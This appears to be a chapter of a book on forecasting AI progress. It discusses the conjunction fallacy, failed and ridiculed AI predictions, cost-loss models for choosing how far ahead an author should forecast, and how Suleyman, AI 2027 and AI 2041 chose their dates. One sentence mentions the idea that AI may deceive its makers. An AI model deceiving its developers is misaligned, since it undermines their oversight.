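Most people know AI through the products they have tried. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, written in April 2025, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, would not even be close by 2030. Its evidence included elementary mistakes by chatbots in everyday use, such as treating an event in 2025 as a possible cause of one in 2024.

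Such mistakes are good evidence about reliability, and a book about where to use AI should discuss them. They are weaker evidence about the next two years, because a product is already behind the laboratory's latest work when it comes out, and the user's impression of it then becomes outdated. Suppose somebody last tried a chatbot a year ago, and the laboratory had finished the model four months before that. The model is now 16 months old. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it has grown about 22-fold since the model was finished. The evidence for this cause is weaker than for growth bias because it consists mostly of examples like the forum post.

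Films probably contribute too, though no experiments support this claim either. When people hear that AI may deceive its makers, they think of a film about a murderous computer, which they know was made up.

Near-term AI predictions resemble science fiction less than they seem to. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026), the writer James Yu scored novels, stories and films against how AI actually developed. The top scorer, Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, got 8.5 out of 10 for how AI reaches people and how they live with it, but 4.7 for what AI can do. None of the five best-scoring works got any points for machines making research discoveries. The scenario *AI 2027* centered on AI that speeds up AI research, so on this point it was closer to what METR later reported than to the best-matching fiction. Yu also found nothing from before 2017 that described chatbots turning,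 within a few years, into agents that discover new mathematics.

### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

The probability that two events both happen is never higher than the probability of either one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found that people often judge it to be higher, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, which Marcus cited against *AI 2027*, people read a short description of the personality of a woman called Linda and thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

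In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then completely suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though the combination had to be less likely.

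Students made a smaller error of the same kind. On average, they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that the earthquake gives the flood a cause. People find it easier to judge how likely a flood would be after an earthquake than how likely both are, and their estimate of the first raises their estimate of the second.

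A detailed scenario can be unlikely even when every step in it sounds likely. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* asks readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. If eight steps each have an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the complete story has a 17% chance. The *AI 2027* team explained a related problem when replying to a reader whose slower scenario included a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests. If each of these events has a 30% chance, the most likely story leaves them all out, but there is about a 66% chance that at least one will happen if they are independent. Each would slow AI down, so a scenario built from the most likely steps will tend to predict AI progress too early.

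Readers who enjoy a detailed story can therefore believe it too readily, while those who notice how unlikely it is may also reject the simple, much more probable claim at its centre. An author can reduce the problem by giving a probability for the simple claim before telling the story. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of students gave a higher estimate for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. That fell to 31% when students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, and to 11% when they also answered in numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages.

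### Clarke's two failures

In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways forecasters wrongly rule things out. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Around 1900, shortly before the Wright brothers flew their airplane, the astronomer Simon Newcomb was sure that no known materials and engines could produce a practical flying machine. In a failure of imagination, the decisive fact is still unknown and the forecaster doesn't consider that it might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought people would never learn what stars are made of, because he could not foresee that scientists would work it out from their light.

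Refusing to extend a well-measured trend in AI is what Arthur C. Clarke called a failure of nerve. The forecasters who in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 were in a position more like that of Auguste Comte, who claimed before the development of spectroscopy that we could never learn what stars are made of. Reasoning models did not exist yet when they made their forecast.

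Arthur C. Clarke's boldness led him to predict intelligent machines too early. According to AInauten's *The case for AI realism* (2026), he told the BBC in 1964 that electronic brains were "complete morons, but this will not be true in another generation". A generation later, around 1990, computers still could not hold a conversation.

### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast about jobs

Forecasters who feel vindicated like to recall being doubted. In 2017 the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee told CNBC that AI would "probably replace 50% of human jobs", and he later said it would happen within ten years. In March 2024 an interviewer asked him whether the forecast still stood, and he replied, "It's actually uncannily accurate" (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). He recalled that people had criticised him for being "too aggressive in 2017, 2018, 2019" and that he had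 been a little nervous himself.

Lee gave no job figures. His evidence was that after generative AI came out, everybody was "on the bandwagon" and believed the pace he had predicted. That shows opinion had moved towards him, but not that half of all jobs were disappearing.

As of December 2026, the forecast has about a year left, and AI has replaced far fewer than half of human jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in Sydney in May 2026 that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs, because AI had eliminated fewer of them than he had expected. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed and pending forecasts, quotes him as saying he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects.

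A generous reader could take "replace" to mean "be able to replace". In a 2018 forecast listed on the website, Lee said that AI would be able to replace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years. But that is a smaller share and a date six years later, so the two forecasts are inconsistent. Unless 2027 is extraordinary, the people who called the first forecast too aggressive were right.

### The case for doubting by default

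Confident forecasts about AI have been failing since the 1950s, and the people who made them were among the best in the field. Boys Who Cried AI lists these early examples:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will do any work a man can do | 1985 | No such machine existed |
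| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not | 2000 | No such machine existed |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine will have average human general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | No such machine existed |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Computing power grew as expected, but the abilities did not arrive |

A sceptic who dismissed all of these forecasts without reading further would have been right about every date. The sceptic can add that the forecasters had arguments, knew more than their critics and were at least as confident as today's forecasters. Marcus made this argument against *AI 2027*, adding more recent promises that driverless cars would be everywhere by 2017 and that chatbots would stop making things up within months. He thought it inexcusable for a team of forecasters not to address that history.

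The website lists 34 forecasts in all. By its count, the dates of 20 have passed, and it marks all 20 as wrong. If these were a fair sample, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, would give the next forecast of this kind a 1 in 22 chance of being right.

The 20 forecasts aren't a fair sample, because a website with that name has no reason to collect forecasts that came true. Most also looked much further ahead than two or three years. The median was ten years, and only three looked ahead three years or less. These include Elon Musk's forecast in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and Masayoshi Son's in 2017 that computers would surpass people on IQ tests within a year. Most of the 20 were about machines matching or surpassing people in general, rather than progress on something already measured. The list is therefore a good reason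 to doubt that AI will do everything by a certain date, but weak evidence about whether a measured ability will keep improving for another two years.

### Counting all the forecasts

To find out whether dismissals are usually right, somebody would have to count how many dismissed forecasts came true and how many failed, and do the same for the forecasts that people believed. The table gives examples of each combination.

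| | Came true | Did not come true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Dismissed** | AI reaches gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI replaces half of jobs by 2027 (almost certainly); Google's Duplex takes over everyday phone tasks, a 2018 promise that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted at the time |
| **Believed** | AI scores about 40% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | Machines remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, as specialists expected |

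Forecasts that people ridiculed and that then came true are memorable because they make good stories. Suppose critics dismiss 200 forecasts, of which 20 come true, and accept another 100, of which 60 come true. The critics were right about nine in ten of the forecasts they dismissed, and the forecasts they accepted were six times as likely to come true. But the 20 dismissed forecasts that came true are enough to fill a chapter, and a reader who saw only those would take ridicule as a sign that a forecast will come true.

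Nobody has a full count like this for AI. Boys Who Cried AI covers only the right-hand column, and admirers of visionaries cite only the top left corner, so neither can give a success rate. The 2022 forecasting tournament comes closer because its questions were chosen in advance. Its participants erred in opposite directions on AI and climate technology, so neither doubt nor belief was the safe choice in both fields.

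### Telling a sound dismissal from a reflex

A reader who feels that a forecast is science fiction can first check whether it extends a measured trend in the thing being forecast. Moravec correctly projected the trend in computing power, but he was forecasting humanlike abilities, which he had no way to measure. Lee forecast job losses to AI but had no series of past losses to extend. METR's task-length metric does measure an ability, though on tasks tidier than most work, so a reader can reasonably accept a projection of it and still doubt what it implies for office work.

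A forecaster should also be able to name the steps in the mechanism and say which one is most likely to fail. Newman's argument about bottlenecks and Marcus's about practice data were sound objections because each picked out a step and gave a reason it might not work. Saying that a forecast sounds like *Star Trek* does neither. If the forecaster has no answer to an objection like Newman's, doubt is reasonable even when the trend is good.

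The forecast also needs a date and a claim clear enough that people could agree on whether it had happened. In 2023 Altman said that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop". He gave no date, so the forecast couldn't be proved wrong, and he could admit to an error in 2026 only because he had privately expected the effect to come sooner.

Sceptics can answer the same questions. Basch named a milestone, a date and a judge when he made his bet, so he can lose it. The date in the forum post about AGI is 1 January 2030, which falls in the month when the typical reader opens a book that goes on sale in July 2028.

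## What a longer view is worth, and how authors have chosen theirs

A forecast for next month is more likely to be right than a forecast for 2030, but it is no use to readers if it leaves them no time to act. The meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote in 1993 that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value only by influencing what people decide. Palmer and Richardson (2014) draw on his work in *Decisions, decisions…!* to explain how weather forecasters calculate that value, and an author can use the same method.

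### The cost-loss model

The cost-loss model describes somebody deciding whether to prepare for bad weather. If they do nothing and the weather comes, they lose L. Precautions prevent the loss but cost C whether or not the weather comes. If the forecast probability of bad weather is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so they should take precautions when pL is larger than C, or when p is larger than C/L. If precautions cost a tenth of the loss, they should take them at any probability above 10%.

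Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, apply the rule to an organiser who can cancel an outdoor event in advance. The option to cancel is worth pL − C when that is positive and zero otherwise, because the organiser doesn't have to cancel at a loss.

The reader of a book also needs time. The forecast has to reach beyond the publication lag and then leave long enough to prepare.

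Suppose an author writes for the owners of small firms, and each passage takes 15 months to reach print. An owner needs 12 months to prepare for a big change in what AI can do, because contracts must be renegotiated and staff retrained. The projection horizon therefore has to be at least 27 months. Preparing costs £20,000, and a firm that isn't ready when the change comes loses £100,000.

The author can forecast one year ahead with a 90% chance of being right, 30 months ahead with a 60% chance, or five years ahead with a 15% chance. The one-year forecast is worth nothing because it comes out three months after the date it is about. The 30-month forecast gives an owner who buys the book at once 15 months to prepare. It is worth £40,000, which is the expected loss of £60,000 minus the £20,000 spent to avoid it. The five-year forecast leaves plenty of time, but it makes no sense to spend £20,000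 to avoid an expected loss of £15,000.

All these numbers are invented. The table shows the value of each forecast, in thousands of pounds, to an owner who reads it on publication day, and how that value changes when some of the numbers change.

| What changes | One year, 90% | 30 months, 60% | Five years, 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| The author publishes online, with no lag | 70 | 40 | 0 |
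| Preparing costs 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing takes three years | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparing takes three years and costs 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The one-year forecast is best for a newsletter, which has almost no lag. The five-year forecast is best only when preparation is slow and cheap compared with the loss, as it can be when choosing what to study at university or leaving room beside a new building for a bigger power supply. When preparing costs £70,000, none of the three forecasts is worth acting on, and the author would do better to tell owners to wait.

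The table assumes that owners would do nothing without the book. Palmer and Richardson measure a forecast against what people would do if they knew only how often the weather is bad, and books need the same correction. An owner who already believed the change was 30% likely would already be preparing, so the author's forecast of 60% would change nothing. But if the author convinced that owner that the chance was really 10%, the owner would save £20,000 in preparation and take on an expected loss of £10,000. A well-founded forecast that something probably won't happen can be worth as much as a warning.

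The model also assumes that the author is well calibrated. Authors usually aren't, but owners can still gain by acting on the 30-month forecast even if the author is quite overconfident. If the true chance is 45% instead of 60%, acting is still worth £25,000. Owners lose money by following the advice only if the true chance is below 20%.

### Readers who open the book late

The table does not show one weakness of the 30-month forecast. An owner who opens the book more than three months after publication has less than a year left, which is too little, and most readers of a book with a three-year reading life open it later than that.

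A longer horizon gives more readers time to act on a forecast, but the forecast is less likely to be right. Suppose the chance of being right falls in a straight line from 60% at 30 months to 15% at 60 months, and people open the book at a steady rate for three years. If h is the horizon in months, the forecast is worth 85 − 1.5h thousand pounds to a reader who has time to use it, and the share of readers who have time is (h − 27)/36. The product of the two is largest at about 42 months. A 42-month forecast has only a 42% chance of being right, but about two in five readers can use it. Averaged over everyone who opens the book, it is worth about £9,000, compared with a little over £3,000 for a 30-month forecast.

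With these numbers, the best horizon is three and a half years, somewhat longer than the 27 to 36 months based on the publishing calendar. It shrinks if people read the book over a shorter period or can prepare faster. If they read it over only one year and need three months to prepare, the best horizon is 30 months, which leaves everybody enough time. Many books sell most of their copies early, which would also shorten the horizon.

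Shortening the publication lag helps more than choosing the horizon well. If the lag falls from 15 months to nine, the best horizon drops to 39 months and the average value rises from about £9,000 to about £13,000. Emergency managers on hurricane coasts benefit similarly from faster evacuations, because they can wait for a better forecast. In *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, Regnier (2020) used American hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018 and found that each six hours cut from the time officials need can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10% in some regions.

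### Why a probability is worth more than a best guess

An author could leave out the 60% and write that the change is coming. Palmer and Richardson tested something similar with two kinds of European weather forecast. One was a single detailed run of a computer model. The other was an ensemble, a set of runs that start from slightly different conditions, in which the share of runs with heavy rain gives its probability. For summer rainfall four and six days ahead, the ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss. The single run had no value to people whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to the possible loss, because they did better by looking only at how often it rains.

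Readers of a book differ in the same way. If the chance is 60%, an owner who can prepare for £20,000 should do so, and one who would need to spend £70,000 should not. Writing "AI will do this by 2030" pushes both to prepare, while "AI might do this by 2030" doesn't help either of them decide. Daniel Wilks, an atmospheric scientist at Cornell University, makes the related point that giving a probability separates the forecaster's job from the decision, which belongs to the person using the forecast. An author rarely knows what it would cost a particular reader to prepare.

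Palmer and Richardson cite Murphy's proof that a forecast's average value, over users with every ratio of cost to loss from 0 to 1, equals its Brier skill score. An author who doesn't know who will read the book therefore has a practical reason to care about calibration.

The model also implies that a good warning will often be a false alarm. According to *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be unnecessary. In some places the figure is over 90%. An author who warns about a rare and very damaging change may be in the same position, and a reader who later counts the failed warnings will think the author was a poor forecaster. The author can guard against this only by printing the probability beside the warning.

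### Deciding now or waiting

The simple model assumes the decision is made once. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, objected that this ignores the value of waiting for the next, more accurate forecast of a storm. Jewson and colleagues give the example of a farmer who can buy seed cheaply in February or wait until March, when seed costs more but the forecast for April is better.

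A business owner with a 60% forecast has the same choice. Preparing now costs £20,000. Suppose that in a year it will be clear whether the change is coming, but preparing in a hurry will then cost £40,000. Waiting costs 60% of that on average, or £24,000, so it is better to prepare now. If hurrying costs only £30,000, waiting costs £18,000 on average and is better. With a 15% forecast, the owner should wait however expensive hurrying is, because even bearing the full loss of £100,000 would cost only £15,000 on average.

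The philosopher David Collingridge described a similar problem for whole societies in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that early on, when people could still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are obvious, controlling it is expensive and slow. In the cost-loss model, C is low while p is uncertain and rises as p becomes clear.

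An author who waits for good evidence before writing a book on AI may be able to explain very accurately how AI has changed hiring, but readers will learn about it after employers have rebuilt their hiring around AI. If the author writes three years earlier, readers could still influence what employers do, but they have little reason to believe the author.

Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read what Collingridge proposed to do about it. He wanted people to make decisions they could correct easily, rather than try to forecast better. For example, they could keep several technical options open, choose designs that still work when somebody makes a mistake, and build many small units instead of a few huge ones. An author can give this advice without knowing when anything will happen, but it helps only readers who haven't yet committed themselves.

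### Suleyman's several horizons

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, published *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar in September 2023. He used different horizons for different claims. His main near-term forecast concerned what he called a Modern Turing Test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on Amazon within a few months. The last row of the table comes from his interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, in the week the book came out.

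| Claim | Distance | Due | How it stands in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI passes the test with a few minor human interventions | Within the next year | September 2024 | Did not happen |
| AI passes the test with no human help | Three to five years | September 2026 to September 2028 | Still open |
| Robots as dexterous as people, which take orders in plain English, for the price of a microwave | Twenty years, possibly much sooner | 2043 | Too early to judge |
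| Fear of runaway self-improvement gives developers a reason to slow down | About ten years | 2033 | Looks much too late |

The one-year forecast was much too early. In March 2025, six months after the forecast date, the best model's task length was still only about an hour. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that what the book forecast was plausible in two years, which was still too soon. The book's wording was also a problem, because a reader who opened it in 2025 could take "the next year" to mean 2026. An author can avoid this by giving the calendar year.

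The forecast of three to five years may still come true. If we count a few months of running a business as 500 hours of one person's work, the length of tasks AI can complete would reach that in early 2028 at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and in the spring of 2029 at the older one of seven months. The first date falls within his range, and the second misses it by more than half a year. Both dates may be too early, because METR's tasks are well defined and running a business includes messier work such as finding customers.

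Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that his timescales were rough because he could predict only in blocks of short, medium and "very far out", which started at 20 years. By ten years he meant the medium block, not that ten was more likely than eight or twelve. He thought everyone was bad at such estimates. At a conference in Oxford in 2011, people had written down when they expected AI as capable as a person, and their answers covered a huge range.

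His ten-year block has aged worst. In 2023 he saw no evidence that developers were heading for a runaway intelligence explosion. In 2026 METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and that November Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow the development of the strongest models. No runaway explosion has happened, so his critics haven't been proved right, but few people now would put the question off until 2033.

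He was too early in predicting an AI that has to deal with suppliers, banks and shoppers, and apparently too late in his predictions about AI research, which a company can speed up on its own.

### A year in the title

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, takes its story to superintelligence by early 2028, about three years ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had meant to take his 2021 post to human-level AI, but he wrote that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The team made the new scenario specific because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, and they accepted that this meant describing only one of many possible futures.

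*AI 2027* says its forecasts become less certain after 2026. Up to the end of that year, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, which the text calls much harder to predict. AI's rise past human ability takes about a year in the story, but the writers thought it plausible that it would go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page calls April 2027 the last point in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

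This worked because the scenario was a website. A publisher with a 15-month lag would have released the same text in July 2026. By then, most of the chapters the authors trusted would have covered past events, and only five months of well-grounded forecast would have remained before the part they trusted least.

The title *AI 2027* caused confusion despite the cautions in the text. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that the team had never been confident about 2027, and that some of the articles had compared its old most likely year with its new median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%.

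Those two dates can be years apart. Suppose the chance that an event happens is 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each of the next few years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance that the event has happened reaches 50% only at the end of 2030. Forecasts of when something will happen often have this shape because a step can be only so much faster than expected but can be much slower, as a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* explained.

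When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one where AI develops faster than in about four-fifths of the futures the team considered possible. Many people saw only the title and missed that description.

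### Twenty years ahead

Kai-Fu Lee looked 20 years ahead in *AI 2041* (2021), which he wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan. He wanted to teach people about AI through stories but thought science fiction too often depended on impossible technologies, such as time travel. He called his version "scientific fiction". The review site Mal Warwick on Books quotes him as saying that the stories use only technologies that exist or that people can reasonably expect to mature within 20 years. Parsons (2021), in *Twenty Years From Now*, reports that Lee also wanted to give a balanced view of AI because he thought too much pessimism could bring about the bad outcomes it predicted.

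Nobody can say yet whether the stories in *AI 2041* are right, and by 2041 few people will be reading them to find out. A 20-year horizon protects an author from being proved wrong, but it doesn't keep the book current. ChatGPT came out little more than a year after *AI 2041*, and Penguin Random House's page for the book advertises a March 2024 edition with a new foreword on ChatGPT. Readers wanted to know how the stories fitted the AI they were using, and few of them had any decision to make about 2041 itself. Someone planning a coastal flood defence to last until 2100 needs long-range forecasts, and perhaps the parents of small children do too, but most people plan a few years ahead at most.

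Novelists look similar distances ahead, but they risk less than a reader who could lose a year retraining for the wrong job, because they can start another book if events overtake them. Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* came out in 2006 and takes place in 2025. Its characters see computer images through contact lenses, and its hero has recovered from Alzheimer's disease. Neither was part of ordinary life by 2025, but the novel is still worth reading for its account of an old man learning to live among people who are always online. Charles Stross set *Halting State* (2007) only about a decade ahead. He later dropped a planned third novel in the series because real events had overtaken its plot.

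### Writing that survives a wrong date

Authors have several ways to write about the future without basing a whole book on one date, but each deprives the reader of something.

**Durable principles.** The author can give advice that holds whenever the change comes, such as signing short contracts with software suppliers and keeping one person who can still do the work by hand. Genus and Stirling note that people who know how similar decisions turned out can avoid big mistakes before they know much about the new technology. In the cost-loss model, such advice makes preparation cheaper but doesn't improve the forecast. If the cost falls from £20,000 to £10,000, even the 15% forecast becomes worth acting on. But the advice loses urgency, because an owner can't learn from a principle whether to spend the money this year or in 2031. A principle so general that it fits every possible future, such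 as "be adaptable", doesn't change anyone's decision.

**Several scenarios.** The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote a set of stories about advanced AI that it describes as "not predictive". They are meant to show plausible paths and the points at which governments would have to make decisions. Scenarios can also be good practice. The AI Futures Project has run its own as a four-hour exercise more than 30 times. The story always starts in April 2027, and the results have ranged from governments leaving everything to the leading company to a third world war. But without probabilities, readers can't tell whether a scenario is worth preparing for, and they may treat four stories as equally likely because the book gives them equal space.

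A scenario can also describe what its authors want. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. After what happened to *AI 2027*, it is a little surprising that the team put a year in the title again, since people who see only the title will probably think the forecast has moved back 13 years.

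**A range of dates.** A range shows how uncertain the author is, and it works best if each date has a probability. An owner who should act on a 20% chance needs an earlier date than one who should wait for a 70% chance, and an author who gives the dates for 20%, 50% and 80% helps both. Ranges are dull, though, and journalists will quote the middle. A reader can plan for both ends of even a wide range. Zvi argued in November 2026 that a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, or on it arriving later.

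**Conditional forecasts.** An author can write that B will follow if A happens. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, so it would not be wrong if governments ordered a pause. In his interview, Suleyman named two developments that would bring his ten-year danger closer: AI that sets its own goals and acts without supervision, and AI that improves its own code. Readers who remembered these could have corrected his date themselves.

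Conditional forecasts last longer than plain ones because they include what the date depends on. They also give the author an easy excuse, since a forecast whose condition never comes true can't fail. Readers need to know how likely the condition is, because "80% likely if" can sound much stronger than the overall forecast. If the condition has a 50% chance and the result follows 80% of the time, the result has only a 40% chance by that route.

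An author can print the argument and keep the dates on a website, where they can be updated. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates to its forecasts, and its history shows how quickly a printed date can become outdated. Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. It was 2027 by the end of 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026, when his colleague Eli Lifland's median was January 2035. In November 2026, everyone who wrote the project's update gave such AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

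Even a frequently updated forecast can be wrong. On 16 August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident", because they had better models and more evidence. Less than three months later they moved their dates sharply. Updates also help only readers who look for them, and someone who borrows the book from a library in 2030 may find that the website is gone.

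Scenarios and principles suit the changes that depend on governments, where forecasters have done worst. For abilities with a measured trend, the author can give a date and a probability. Putting the date in a paragraph that a new edition can replace, rather than in the title or a chapter heading, can limit the damage if the forecast is wrong. Letting critics find mistakes before readers act on them also helps. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for each error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

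An author who finishes a manuscript in October 2027 could write, for example, that there is a 60% chance that by April 2030 an AI agent will do most of a small firm's bookkeeping, with a person checking it once a month. The author could add that this is much less likely if the length of tasks AI can do hasn't at least quadrupled by the end of 2028. A quadrupling is about what the older, slower trend would produce. Someone who opens the book in January 2029 can check whether it happened and decide how far to trust the rest of the page.
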